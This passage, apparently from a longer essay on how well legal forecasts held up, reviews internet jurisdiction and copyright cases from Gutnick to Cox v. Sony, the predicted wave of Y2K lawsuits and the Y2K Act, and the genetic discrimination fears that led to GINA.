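Australia's highest court soon took up the comparison with newspapers. Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, sued Dow Jones over an article in *Barron's* that he said portrayed him as a tax evader and money launderer. Dow Jones had put the article on a server in New Jersey and wanted the case heard there. In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), the High Court held that defamation happens where people download and read the article, so Gutnick could sue in Victoria for damage to his reputation there. Dow Jones warned that publishers would have to consult the law of every country from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe. The judges found this unrealistic, since a publisher can usually tell where the person it is writing about lives. Dow Jones settled in 2004. In 2010, Congress barred American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. Whether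 a foreign plaintiff can collect damages now depends largely on whether the publisher has assets outside the United States, as Goldsmith would have expected.

Companies now routinely block users by location. Streaming services offer different films in different countries, and in 2024 Pornhub blocked users in Texas rather than check their ages. Many people get round such blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another place. Johnson and Post described this method accurately but were wrong to think it would make blocking futile. China has blocked Facebook since 2009 and remains the world's largest exporter of goods. This counts against Barlow's and Easterbrook's forecasts, and against Johnson and Post's exception for countries that want to trade.

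Johnson and Post did foresee that states would claim power over distant websites. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, covers companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. The *Los Angeles Times* and other American papers at first blocked European readers. In 2023, regulators fined Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin, 1.2 billion euros. They have had less success with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from online photographs. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes the regulators' authority over it.

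Goldsmith's forecast about borders was mostly right. He may have underrated the risk that a website owner could become liable simply by travelling, which he mentioned but thought relatively insignificant. In 2006 American agents arrested David Carruthers, the British head of an online betting company, while he was changing planes in Dallas, and he later went to prison. That year Congress also told American banks and card companies to block payments to illegal gambling sites, the sort of indirect control Goldsmith had in mind.

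Johnson and Post were perhaps half right. They foresaw the conflicts between countries and a good deal of private rule-making. Since 1999, private panels have decided many disputes over internet addresses under a policy that every buyer of a .com name accepts by contract, and large platforms run elaborate systems for judging users' posts. But companies write most of those rules, and the rules remain subject to national law.

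Barlow's forecast about borders failed. He conceded that governments would still rule over people's bodies, but did not seem to notice how much this weakened his forecast, since the people who run websites can go to prison. The US Supreme Court, a branch of a government he had dismissed, struck down the indecency ban he was protesting.

### Copyright law gets ready

Officials had been working on the problem of copying for longer. In September 1995 a Clinton administration group led by Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents, published *Intellectual Property and the National Information Infrastructure*, usually known as the White Paper. The White Paper warned that networks would let people make and send perfect copies on a huge scale, and that people would break the technical locks publishers used to stop them. It recommended that Congress ban devices made mainly to defeat those locks. It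 also argued that online services should remain liable for their customers' infringement, because they were better placed than copyright owners to prevent it.

A bill based on the White Paper stalled in 1996. Lehman's proposals fared better in Geneva, where governments agreed that December on treaties requiring legal protection for digital locks. Congress implemented the treaties in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. In *Does technology require new law?*, the economist David Friedman described the locks as "virtual barbed wire" that publishers were putting around works that copyright law could no longer protect in practice. Most people could not break the locks themselves, but someone who could was able to give everyone else the tools over the internet. Congress therefore prohibited both breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying tools for doing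 so.

Online services lobbied hard against the White Paper's advice about them, and Congress rejected it. Section 230 does not cover copyright, so the DMCA created a separate protection called a safe harbour. A company that hosts users' files does not have to pay damages for users' infringement that it did not know about, provided it follows a procedure known as notice and takedown. The copyright owner sends the company a notice identifying the work and the copy, and the company promptly removes the copy and tells the user. A user who thinks this was a mistake can send a counter-notice, and the company must then restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Companies must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

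Copyright owners have used the procedure far more than anyone in 1998 is likely to have imagined. They have asked Google to remove more than ten billion web addresses from its search results alone. Some notices were foolish. In 2007 Universal had YouTube take down a 29-second video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. Lenz sued, and the Ninth Circuit held that owners must consider fair use before they send a notice, but the case took eleven years to settle.

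### Napster and Grokster

The mass copying began within four years of the White Paper. Shawn Fanning released Napster in 1999. It let users copy songs directly from one another's computers, while Napster's servers kept an index of which users had which songs. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the Ninth Circuit held that the company was probably liable for its users' infringement, since it knew about the copying, helped with it and could have blocked it. Napster shut down its service that July.

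Grokster distributed similar software but kept no central index, so it could say it did not know what people were copying. It also relied on a 1984 decision about Sony's Betamax video recorder, in which the U.S. Supreme Court had protected sellers of copying equipment with substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court unanimously held that the Sony decision did not protect a company that encouraged infringement. Grokster had tried to attract former Napster users and earned more from advertising the more they copied, and it closed within months of the ruling.

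The White Paper was right about the harm and roughly right about who would sue. Its legal changes mattered less, because the judges in both cases relied mainly on old doctrines about helping others infringe. Barlow was right that copying would be almost free and very hard to stop. He defended his declaration 20 years later, and Wired's *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016) called the copyright wars perhaps his strongest example. But property law did apply, and it forced both companies to close. Record labels also sued or threatened some 35,000 individuals between 2003 and 2008.

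### Garage doors and toner

The ban on breaking digital locks worked as intended in some early cases. In 2000, film studios used it to stop a hacker magazine from posting a program that unscrambled DVDs, although the program had already spread widely. Manufacturers then began to use the ban against competitors who had nothing to do with piracy.

Chamberlain made garage door openers that changed their signal after each use, and Skylink sold a cheaper remote control that could still operate them. Chamberlain argued that the remote illegally bypassed a lock on the copyrighted software inside the opener. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled for Skylink. The judges thought that homeowners were entitled to use the software they had bought, and that the ban on bypassing such locks applied only where doing so had some reasonable connection with copyright infringement.

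Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to return the empty ones only to Lexmark. The printer would print only after exchanging a code with a chip in the cartridge. Static Control sold a chip that imitated Lexmark's, so that other companies could refill the cartridges. A trial judge stopped sales of the imitation chip in 2003, but an appeals court lifted the order in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Anyone who owned the printer could read its software from the memory, so the code exchange did not really guard it. Lexmark's case under the ban failed, though the companies fought over other claims for another decade.

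The White Paper did not foresee these disputes. It focused on films, music and software that people wanted to copy, and did not allow for cheap chips putting copyrighted code in so many ordinary products. The two rulings limited the damage, but not everywhere. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit declined to require a connection with infringement, the requirement that had protected Skylink from liability.

Congress had provided one way to relax the ban on breaking locks. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can exempt certain uses. The first set, in 2000, had two exemptions. The list now includes repairs to cars, tractors and medical devices. The latest set, which runs from October 2024 to October 2027, added repairs to commercial kitchen equipment, after complaints that only the manufacturer's technicians could fix restaurants' ice-cream machines. People who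 want to keep an exemption have to ask for it again each time. In 2012 the Librarian dropped one that let people unlock new mobile phones, and Congress restored it in 2014. The exemptions do not allow anyone to sell tools for breaking locks, so a restaurant owner may have the right to fix a machine but be unable to buy the software to do it.

Lessig came closer than the White Paper to foreseeing these problems. His warning fits what happened in 2009, when Amazon discovered that a supplier had no rights to its edition of George Orwell's *1984* and deleted the book from customers' Kindles. A bookshop could hardly have taken back a pirated paperback it had sold. But like the White Paper, he was thinking of books and music rather than garage doors, and in music the digital locks did not last. Apple dropped them from the songs it sold that same year. His idea for a children's mode took until 2025,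 when California passed a law requiring operating systems to ask for a user's age and pass an age range on to apps. He deserves a hit for foreseeing how governments and companies would use code, and half a mark for foreseeing where the disputes would arise.

### What an internet provider owes

Copyright owners also sued the companies that connect people to the internet. In 2018, more than 50 record labels sued Cox, a provider based in Atlanta. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) reports that a monitoring firm had sent Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices, and that the labels accused Cox of keeping repeat offenders for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court upheld only part of the verdict and ordered a new trial on damages. Insurance Journal's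 *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026) reports that the new trial could have cost Cox up to $1.5 billion.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or sold a service tailored to it. Continuing to provide a connection to a customer known to infringe is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept a broader test and left room for other kinds of liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications,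 Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

The ruling may weaken the bargain Congress made in 1998, because companies close the accounts of repeat infringers and answer notices largely to keep their safe harbour. A company that would not be liable anyway has less need of that protection. Websites that store users' files still have reason to comply, because copyright owners can also sue a company that profits directly from infringement it has the power to stop. Sidley's *Commercial Litigation and Disputes Update* (2026) lists the scope of such claims among the open questions.

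### Did general law cope?

Easterbrook was right about a large share of the cases. The judges in Gutnick's case applied ordinary defamation law, and courts decided *Napster*, *Grokster* and *Cox* mainly under judge-made doctrines that predate the internet. Courts have also usually enforced standard-form contracts, though Easterbrook helped bring that about. In June 1996 he wrote the leading opinion, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which upheld a licence that buyers found inside a software box.

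He was also perceptive about payment. He thought the ideal price for something people can use without using it up was a flat fee, with no charge per use. Music subscriptions work this way, and streaming now brings in most of the recorded music industry's revenue. He had pictured files that carried their own terms and negotiated with each user's computer, but in practice companies such as Spotify make deals with the labels. He also complained that nobody could say how far fair use went, and that complaint applies equally to today's copyright suits over AI training.

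General law did less well with websites that host other people's files. In 1993 a federal judge in Florida held the operator of a small bulletin board liable for *Playboy* photographs that users had uploaded, although the operator said he had not known about them. Two years later a judge in California was more lenient in a similar case. The DMCA protected companies that followed its procedure, including YouTube when Viacom sued it for $1 billion in 2007. Courts might have worked out a comparable rule without Congress, but the Supreme Court did not do so for access providers until 2026.

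Internet addresses also needed some special law. Easterbrook had partly expected this, since he wanted clearer property rights in them. Judges had managed to apply trademark law to people who registered famous names to sell them to the trademark owners. But they had trouble when the registrant was anonymous or abroad, and in 1999 Congress let trademark owners sue over the address itself.

His doubts about a law against tampering have held up better than the White Paper's confidence. He suggested that existing copyright law might already cover someone who stripped the protection from a file. It would not have covered someone who only supplied the tools, so the ban did extend the law. It is much less clear that the ban reduced copying, because one person who removes the protection can share the file with everyone else.

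## The year 2000 computer fault: a predicted wave of lawsuits

Many computers in the 1990s stored only the last two digits of a year. Their programs treated every year as beginning with 19, so they would read "00" as 1900. Programmers had adopted the short form decades earlier, largely to save memory. Mulvin (2020), in *Distributing Liability*, traces the first warnings to 1971, when the programmer Bob Bemer, writing in a computer journal, urged "extreme caution" with shortened years.

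Programs that handled dates after 1999 began failing before 2000. The U.S. Congress's *House Report 105-827* describes a three-year contract that a Defense Department agency began in January 1997. The agency's computer put the end date in 1900 and produced a notice that the contract was 97 years overdue.

The fault, usually called Y2K, is an unusually clean test of legal forecasting. Everyone knew when most of the failures would come. Forecasters estimated that the lawsuits would cost up to a trillion dollars, and Congress passed a law in anticipation of them less than six months before the date.

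### Where the trillion dollars came from

The figure seems to have started as a guess by Gartner, a consulting firm. Gartner estimated that repairing the world's software would cost $300 billion to $600 billion. It also put damage awards at $1 trillion, assuming that each dollar of actual damage would produce several dollars in awards. By September 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Year 2000 Bug Is Likely to Infest Courtrooms Now*, the firm readily conceded that this was guesswork. "Nobody really knows," said Lou Marcoccio, who directed its research on the subject.

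Jeff Jinnett, a New York lawyer, gave the same figure to underwriters at Lloyd's of London, and Tech Monitor reports that he applied it to the United States alone. Jinnett ran his firm's year 2000 practice, so he had a business interest in the forecast. FindLaw's *Litigation Already Underway* then attributed the figure to Lloyd's itself, and Senator Robert Bennett told a hearing that Lloyd's accepted it.

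Other estimates varied widely. Strassmann (1997) reported that Capers Jones, a software consultant, expected litigation to cost $100 billion in the United States. A year later Jones put damage awards worldwide at $300 billion, and said they could have reached $1 trillion without the government intervention he expected. Kaner, a lawyer with long experience of software, thought a trillion dollars was more than the American legal system could handle. Some lawyers had told him to expect almost no suits, because customers would find it nearly impossible to sue software companies.

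Congress had been discussing liability since 1996. At a House hearing in March 1997, the lawyer Vito Peraino called the fault "a litigation catastrophe waiting to happen". In 1998 Congress worked mainly on a narrower problem. Companies would not tell one another whether their systems were ready because they feared being sued if they were wrong. That October, Congress passed a law to protect honest disclosures. The House report from the same month said it would be counterproductive to excuse companies for building bad products.

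By March 1999 the debate had moved on to the lawsuits themselves, and the trillion-dollar figure was prominent. The transcript *Y2K Computer Litigation* (Federal News Service, 1999) shows two House members using it on 9 March and a third, Constance Morella, speaking of "several trillion dollars". Thomas Donohue, president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, told the members that he represented both future claimants and future defendants.

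The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem held a hearing two days later, published as *Y2K in the Courts* (1999). Senator Orrin Hatch, who had his own bill, reconstructed the figure from two other estimates. Another consulting firm, Giga, expected two or three dollars of litigation for every dollar that companies spent on repairs. If repairs cost $300 billion to $600 billion, litigation would cost $600 billion to $1.8 trillion.

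This calculation makes the cost of lawsuits rise with spending on repairs, although repairs were supposed to prevent lawsuits. Hatch also quoted Jones's more sensible ratio, ten dollars of litigation for every dollar *not* spent on repairs, but nobody knew how much would go unspent. The total came from a worldwide repair bill, but Hatch compared it with the annual cost of civil litigation in the United States.

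Several people in the room doubted the number. Michael Spencer, who had brought some of the early suits, said it could not be supported by "any intellectually honest observer". Charles Rothfeld, a lawyer for the semiconductor industry who wanted legislation, agreed that nobody could have much confidence in it. He thought there was better evidence that lawsuits were coming, since some 500 law firms had set up year 2000 practices by the previous August. Bennett, who chaired the committee, thought the figure was too high but still expected a wave of suits that would peak in 2000. Hatch expected the wave to start on or about 3 January, the first Monday of the year.

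### What the Y2K Act did

The Chamber of Commerce and about 90 industry representatives drafted a proposal in early 1999. Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed it, and President Clinton threatened a veto. Mulvin writes that Republicans hoped the issue would force Vice President Al Gore to choose between the trial lawyers, traditional Democratic allies, and the technology companies he was courting. Clinton signed a compromise on 20 July.

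Under the Y2K Act, a customer had to send each company a detailed notice of the problem and give it 30 days to answer before suing, according to FindLaw's *New Federal Y2K Act Reins in Year 2000 Lawsuits*. A company that offered to repair the fault or try mediation got 60 more days. A customer who sued had to list the defects and damages in detail.

The Act also capped punitive damages against individuals of modest means and firms with fewer than 50 employees at the lesser of $250,000 or three times the compensation, unless the defendant had meant to cause injury. FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily* adds that the Act restricted claims for lost profits outside contract cases.

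The Act's rule on shared liability mattered most where several companies had worked on one system. Suppose a manufacturer and an installer negligently cause a shop to lose $100,000, and a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the manufacturer and 70% to the installer. Under the traditional rule in many states, the shop could collect the full $100,000 from the manufacturer, which would then have to seek $70,000 from the installer. Under the Act, the manufacturer would usually owe only its own $30,000.

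The Act applied to suits filed after 1 January 1999 over failures that occurred before 2003. It left out claims for death or personal injury and, for the most part, claims under the securities laws.

### The first suit and the final count

Produce Palace, a grocery in Warren, Michigan, filed the first suit. Its owners, Mark Yarsike and Sam Katz, had paid almost $100,000 for a computerised system of cash registers. The whole system could crash, sometimes for hours, when a customer paid with a credit card that expired in 2000. Yarsike told the Senate committee that shoppers abandoned full carts and that technicians came more than 200 times.

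In the summer of 1997 Produce Palace sued the manufacturer, TEC America, and the installer, All American Cash Register. TEC replied that it had no contract with the store and blamed the installer. A judge dismissed some of the claims, and the parties then settled for $250,000, of which TEC paid $240,000. The case closely matched what lawyers were predicting, with a customer suing over a date fault and the suppliers blaming one another. Yarsike said the fault had nearly closed his business, yet it would take four million $250,000 settlements to reach a trillion dollars.

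Many of the suits that followed were about smaller problems. Six groups of customers sued Intuit because older versions of its Quicken software could not handle online banking dates after 1999. Intuit promised a free repair soon after the first suit, but the other five groups still sued. Jeffrey Klafter, whose firm had filed three suits against various companies over the year 2000 fault, told the Los Angeles Times that lawyers had brought the early cases as much for marketing as for legal reasons. He expected the big cases to come once the computers had failed.

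The predicted wave of lawsuits did not come. The best count is in *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000), by GAO, the congressional auditor, which found 95 cases that raised year 2000 issues. Plaintiffs filed two in 1997, 51 in 1998, 41 in 1999 and one in 2000. Filings peaked more than a year before the date Hatch expected them to start.

The count is certainly incomplete. Only Hawaii and New Jersey could search their court records for such cases, so GAO relied mostly on a legal database and on lists kept by law firms and publishers. It could not find disputes that ended with a notice and a repair, and it stopped looking in August 2000, when many customers still had time to sue. But even if there were a thousand times as many disputes, they would have had to cost more than $10 million each for the forecast to be right.

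Parties invoked the Act in 18 of the 95 cases, and the defendant was the first to invoke it in 15 of those. Lucent Technologies cited it eight days after Clinton signed it. In Iowa, three hospitals sued the supplier of their records system on behalf of themselves and other hospitals. The judge held that the Act required at least 100 members for a class action and that the hospitals had identified at most 81, so they could sue only for themselves.

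### Asking insurers to pay for the repairs

GAO also found 11 cases about insurance. The only suit from 2000 appears to be one of these, a dispute between the manufacturer Owens Corning and an insurer. In several of the insurance cases, companies had repaired their computers in time to prevent any breakdown and wanted their insurers to pay for the work.

Several companies sought to recover the cost of fixing their computers from their insurers under a "sue and labor" clause. The clause comes from marine insurance, where the insurer agrees to refund reasonable rescue costs so that the owner will spend money to save a sinking ship. Many policies on buildings and equipment also contain one. GTE, a telephone company, sued Allendale Mutual and other insurers for $381 million in June 1999. It argued that it had rescued its computers in the same way, and that its policies covered the "destruction,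 distortion or corruption" of data and software. Xerox, Nike, Unisys and the Port of Seattle brought similar claims. Kmart's insurers answered that Kmart had spent the money to comply with the 1998 disclosure law.

The insurers won the leading cases, against the Port of Seattle in a Washington appeals court in 2002 and against GTE in a federal appeals court in 2004. A rescue clause covers only the cost of preventing a loss that the policy would have paid for. These policies excluded losses from defects in the insured property itself, and the two-digit year was such a defect.

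Forecasters had partly predicted this. In ESJ's *Round Table Year 2000 Litigation* (1998), participants predicted many lawsuits against insurers, especially over new clauses excluding year 2000 losses. They identified the right defendants but expected the plaintiffs to be companies whose computers had failed or whose customers had sued them.

### Repairs, the Act or a bad estimate

Court records alone cannot show whether the predicted wave of lawsuits never came because the warning led people to prevent it or because the danger was never serious. The same problem arises with genetic discrimination, but the two explanations are easier to tell apart for the year 2000 fault because each implies something that can be checked.

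If the Act prevented the predicted wave of lawsuits, people should still have filed the claims it did not cover, including the suits lawyers had predicted over injuries from faulty equipment and by shareholders whose stock had fallen. GAO looked for any case that raised year 2000 issues, whether or not the Act applied, and found none from 2000. The waiting period does not explain this either, since someone who suffered a failure on 1 January and gave notice promptly could have sued by early April at the latest.

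The Act may still have discouraged some weaker claims. Harris Miller, who led a technology trade group, told IT World Canada that the law had kept companies from being drawn into "a legal firestorm". Senator Patrick Leahy, who had asked for the GAO count, thought big companies had mostly used it to delay relief to consumers. Either account could fit the 18 cases, but neither man had figures on how many customers gave notice and then never sued.

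Repairs are a better explanation, because the fault was real and some of the harm was serious. Mulvin reports that a date error at a hospital in Sheffield, England, gave 154 pregnant women wrong results from prenatal tests, and that at least two terminations followed. Fear of lawsuits probably encouraged repairs too, and so helped to prevent the lawsuits that had been predicted. A Chicago Tribune editorial from January 2000, which the legal blog Overlawyered quoted, said that businesses had feared "lawyers waiting to pounce" as well as the fault.

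Comparison with other countries provides a rough check on how much the repairs achieved. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States in proportion to their size, and none of them had a disaster in January 2000. This suggests many unrepaired systems would have failed only in minor ways. But Russia depended less on computers, and all three countries could use corrected software that international suppliers had prepared for customers elsewhere. The comparison weakens the case that repairs prevented a catastrophe, but it does not show that they were wasted.

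*Battling over the Bug* (Sang 2000) found no decided year 2000 cases in England, Canada or Australia, while at least 40 were pending in the United States. None of the three countries had passed a law like the Y2K Act. But Sang was writing before the date change, and all three had spent heavily on repairs. The loser of a civil case in these countries also usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, which discourages speculative suits. The lack of decided cases in England is some evidence against giving the Act much credit, but it is unclear how much of that lack was due to the repairs and how much to the legal system.

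Hatch's version of the trillion-dollar forecast assumed $300 billion to $600 billion of repairs and added the litigation on top, so repairs on that scale can't explain why the litigation failed to appear. Gartner had predicted that a quarter to a half of computerised organisations would not be ready in time, and repairs that went better than anyone expected might explain a forecast that was several times too high, but this one was too high by a much larger factor. The firm that first published the figure had already called it a guess.

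The fairest grade for the trillion-dollar figure is a false alarm. The broader warning, that computer failures would lead to many more suits after the date than before it, probably prevented some of the suits it predicted, though nobody can say how many. Forecasters did well at predicting who would sue whom and on what legal claims, mostly breach of contract and warranty. But a legislator in 1999 mainly needed to know how many suits to expect, and the lawyers who told Kaner to expect almost none were much closer on that question than the witnesses who quoted a trillion dollars.

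## Genetic testing: feared discrimination and the disputes that came

The US government launched the Human Genome Project in October 1990 as a fifteen-year effort to read all of human DNA. James Watson, who ran the National Institutes of Health's part of the project, had promised to spend 3% of his budget on the ethical, legal and social questions it would raise, and Congress later raised the minimum to 5%. The money paid for a far more organised attempt to forecast such problems than cars, aeroplanes or the internet had received.

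The programme's first five-year plan listed the institutions that might treat people unfairly because of their genes. Insurers and employers came first, followed by the criminal justice system, schools, adoption and the armed forces. The plan also named privacy and patents as subjects for research.

In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied scientific questions for Congress until 1995, reported on a survey of genetic testing at the 500 largest American companies. Of the 330 that answered, only 12 said they were currently screening workers' genes or checking workers for genetic damage.

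In 1994 the Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academy of Sciences, published *Assessing Genetic Risks*, which the genome programme partly funded. The report's committee wanted laws to stop health insurers from considering medical risks, genetic or otherwise, and to stop employers from collecting genetic information unless it was clearly relevant to the job. A genome programme task force had taken much the same view of health insurance a year earlier.

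These bodies all mainly predicted that as tests became cheaper and more common, insurers would turn away healthy people whose genes put them at risk of disease, and employers would avoid hiring them. This was a reasonable fear in the United States in the early 1990s. Insurers that sold policies to individuals were already refusing sick people, and many large employers paid their workers' medical bills, so a gene for an expensive disease looked like a future cost to both.

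### Looking for victims

Paul Billings, Marvin Natowicz and four colleagues published the first survey of genetic discrimination cases in 1992. They wrote to 1,119 people who worked in genetics and related fields and asked for examples. Forty-two replied. The researchers discarded 13 replies, and the other 29 described 41 incidents, 32 involving insurance and seven involving jobs.

Billings, Natowicz and others published another, larger survey in 1996. They sent questionnaires to nearly 28,000 people with a genetic condition in the family, such as Huntington's disease, which is fatal and usually begins in middle age. Of the 917 who replied, 455 reported discrimination, which is about half of those who replied but less than 2% of those who were sent the questionnaire.

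The surveys gave good evidence that discrimination happened but did not reliably measure how often. People with a grievance had the most reason to answer, and the researchers generally heard only their side. *Preempting Discrimination* (Roberts 2010) describes another survey, in which doctors and genetics professionals knew of 582 people who had lost out on jobs or insurance because of a genetic predisposition. The researchers who ran it conceded that the number was modest compared with all the patients these professionals saw.

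Many of the stories also differed from the forecasts, which were about healthy people who might become ill later. In 2004 a federal advisory committee collected letters and testimony from people who said they had suffered genetic discrimination. One mother wrote that her son's dental insurance would not pay for the dentures he needed because of an inherited disorder. As Roberts points out, the insurer was refusing to cover a condition he already had. Tonia Phillips's story was closer to the forecasts. After she tested positive for a gene that raises the risk of breast cancer and had preventive surgery, her boss complained about insurance costs and offered to pay her to move to her husband's plan.

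By the late 1990s more than half the states had restricted health insurers' use of genetic information, so Mark Hall and Stephen Rich of Wake Forest University could compare states with and without such laws. In a study of seven states, published in 2000, they interviewed insurers and others and tested the market directly. They found almost no well-documented cases of a health insurer asking for or using the genetic test results of someone without symptoms. This was true before and after the laws passed, and in states that had none.

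The likely reason is that an insurer gains little from learning that a customer may get cancer in twenty years if it expects to lose her within a few. But Hall and Rich also thought the laws had changed what insurers regarded as legitimate, making them less likely to use genetic tests in the future.

In a 2008 Georgetown University study, which Roberts also cites, insurers assessed hypothetical applicants who had genetic test results. In seven of 92 decisions, the insurers would have refused cover, charged more or excluded some conditions. So at least a few were willing to discriminate if they had the information.

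### A law passed before the harm

The first federal bill on genetic information dates from 1990. It concerned disclosure and died in committee, according to *Protecting Privacy to Prevent Discrimination*. Bills against discrimination began in 1995, many of them from Representative Louise Slaughter of New York. After more than two dozen attempts, Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in 2008, by votes of 95 to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 1 in the House.

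The Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* explains the law's two main parts. Title I forbids health insurers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information, for instance by charging someone more. Title II forbids employers to use it in hiring, firing and other decisions. Employers also may not acquire the information, with six narrow exceptions set out by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title II.

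"Genetic information" includes the genetic test results of a person and their relatives, and the illnesses those relatives have had. An employer who asks whether an applicant's mother had cancer is therefore asking for genetic information. The Act does not cover discrimination based on an illness a person already has, and it exempts employers with fewer than 15 workers. It also does not cover life insurance, disability insurance or long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and similar help.

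Roberts calls GINA the first "preemptive" antidiscrimination statute in American history. She means that Congress passed it before the discrimination was widespread, not that it displaced state law. Earlier laws on race, age and disability responded to long records of exclusion. With GINA, both sides agreed that the record of discrimination was thin. Opponents called the bill a remedy in search of a problem. Slaughter answered that Congress should not wait until hundreds or thousands of people had suffered.

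Supporters also had a reason to act even if discrimination was rare. In one study, a third of the women offered a test related to breast cancer refused it, citing possible discrimination. If fear kept people away from tests and medical research, a law could help just by reassuring them. Roberts notes that people may have had other reasons for refusing, such as not wanting to know the answer.

She found only three federal disputes from before GINA that clearly involved genetic information. The best known concerned the railway company Burlington Northern Santa Fe (BNSF). When workers complained that their jobs had given them carpal tunnel syndrome, the company secretly tested some of them for a genetic predisposition to it, presumably hoping to show that the work was not to blame. The EEOC sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, and BNSF settled in 2002 for $2.2 million without admitting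 that it had broken the law. In another of the three, a government laboratory in California had secretly tested its recruits for syphilis, pregnancy and the sickle cell trait. It also settled for $2.2 million.

These cases showed that at least two large employers had secretly tested people. They also showed that victims could get money under existing laws, which opponents took as proof that a new one was unnecessary. Supporters replied that the Supreme Court had read the disability law narrowly in 1999, so it might not protect a healthy person whose employer correctly believed she was at risk. Four months after GINA passed, Congress widened the disability law. Roberts thinks this would have weakened the supporters' case if the debate had lasted a little longer.

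Roberts expected that employees of state governments might not be able to collect damages under GINA because Congress had acted early. A state normally cannot be sued for damages without its consent. Congress can remove that protection through its power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, but the Supreme Court has required evidence that states had a pattern of violating people's constitutional rights. When Congress passed GINA, it had hardly any such evidence about genetic discrimination.

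In 2001, Hall told a reporter that legislating in advance is hard because "you don't fully know the dimensions of the problem".

### Family histories

Before suing under GINA, a worker normally has to file a complaint, called a charge, with the EEOC. The EEOC (2025) reports that 201 charges included a genetic claim in fiscal year 2010, the first in which Title II applied, and 361 in 2023. The other figures below come from Insurance Journal (2016), the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) and Lathrop GPM's *EEOC FY2022 Statistics Released*.

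| Fiscal year | Charges with a genetic claim | All charges | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 201 | 99,922 | 0.20% |
| 2015 | 257 | 89,385 | 0.29% |
| 2019 | 209 | 72,675 | 0.29% |
| 2020 | 440 | 67,448 | 0.65% |
| 2022 | 444 | 73,485 | 0.60% |
| 2023 | 361 | 81,055 | 0.45% |

The jump in 2020 probably had more to do with Covid than with genetics. Employers began asking workers whether anyone in their family was ill, and under GINA a relative's illness counts as genetic information. Between 2016 and 2019, 13% to 21% of the cases the agency closed ended in the worker's favour. In 2020 the share rose to 31%. Workers received between $0.4 million and $0.8 million a year from all the genetic charges combined.

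The EEOC itself has rarely sued over genetic information. Two of its 111 lawsuits in 2024 (1.8%) included GINA claims, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024*. Duane Morris' *Signaling a Slowdown* (2025) found no such suits in 2025, and Mondaq found none in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year.

The annual counts do not separate genetic tests from family history, but the lawsuits point fairly clearly to family history. The EEOC's first class action under GINA was against Founders Pavilion, a nursing home that had asked new recruits about their family medical history. It settled in 2014 for $370,000. About $110,000 of that went to the 138 people who had been asked, or $800 each, and the rest went to five women with claims about disability or pregnancy. In 2023 the retail chain Dollar General paid $1 million to settle a similar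 case. Applicants for warehouse jobs in Alabama had to tell a medical examiner about cancer, diabetes and heart disease in their families. The EEOC sued on behalf of 498 of them, and of others who had lost job offers because of conditions such as high blood pressure.

In these cases, the genetic claim concerned employers' requests for genetic information. According to the EEOC, the people who lost jobs at Founders Pavilion and Dollar General lost them because of disability or pregnancy. The Institute of Medicine's advice to restrict what employers could collect was therefore closer to the eventual disputes than its warning about how employers would use the results.

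Factor One, a pharmacy that sold expensive drugs for haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder, sought out job applicants whom employers had been expected to reject. It asked applicants whether they or their children had the disorder, because it wanted to recruit such people as customers. The EEOC alleged that employees who bought their medicine elsewhere lost their jobs, while those who bought it from Factor One kept theirs despite worse performance reviews. The case settled in 2024 for $515,000.

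Roberts returned to the subject in 2019 with another law professor, Bradley Areheart. They looked for every federal GINA case from the law's first ten years and found 48, of which 26 involved someone losing a job. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, none of the cases alleged discrimination based on a genetic test result. Most plaintiffs lost, often because they had volunteered the information or could not prove that the employer had it.

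A few such disputes arose outside the courts. In 2010 Pamela Fink, who worked for an energy company in Connecticut, complained to the authorities that she had lost her job after telling her employer that she carried a breast cancer gene and was having preventive surgery. Her complaint closely matched the forecast, but it never led to a published ruling, so a search of court decisions would miss it.

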